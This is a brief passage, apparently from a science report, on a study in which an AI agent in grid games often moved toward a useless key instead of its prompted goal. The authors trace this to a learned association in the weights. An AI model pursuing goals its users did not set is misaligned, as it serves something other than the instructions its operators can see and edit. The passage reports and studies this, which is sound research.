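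Something besides the goal in the prompt also seems to influence the agent's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some grids, and the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. When it made a wrong move, 75% of the time the move was toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction to keys is somewhere in the weights, unlike the instruction to reach the goal square, which anyone can change by editing the prompt.
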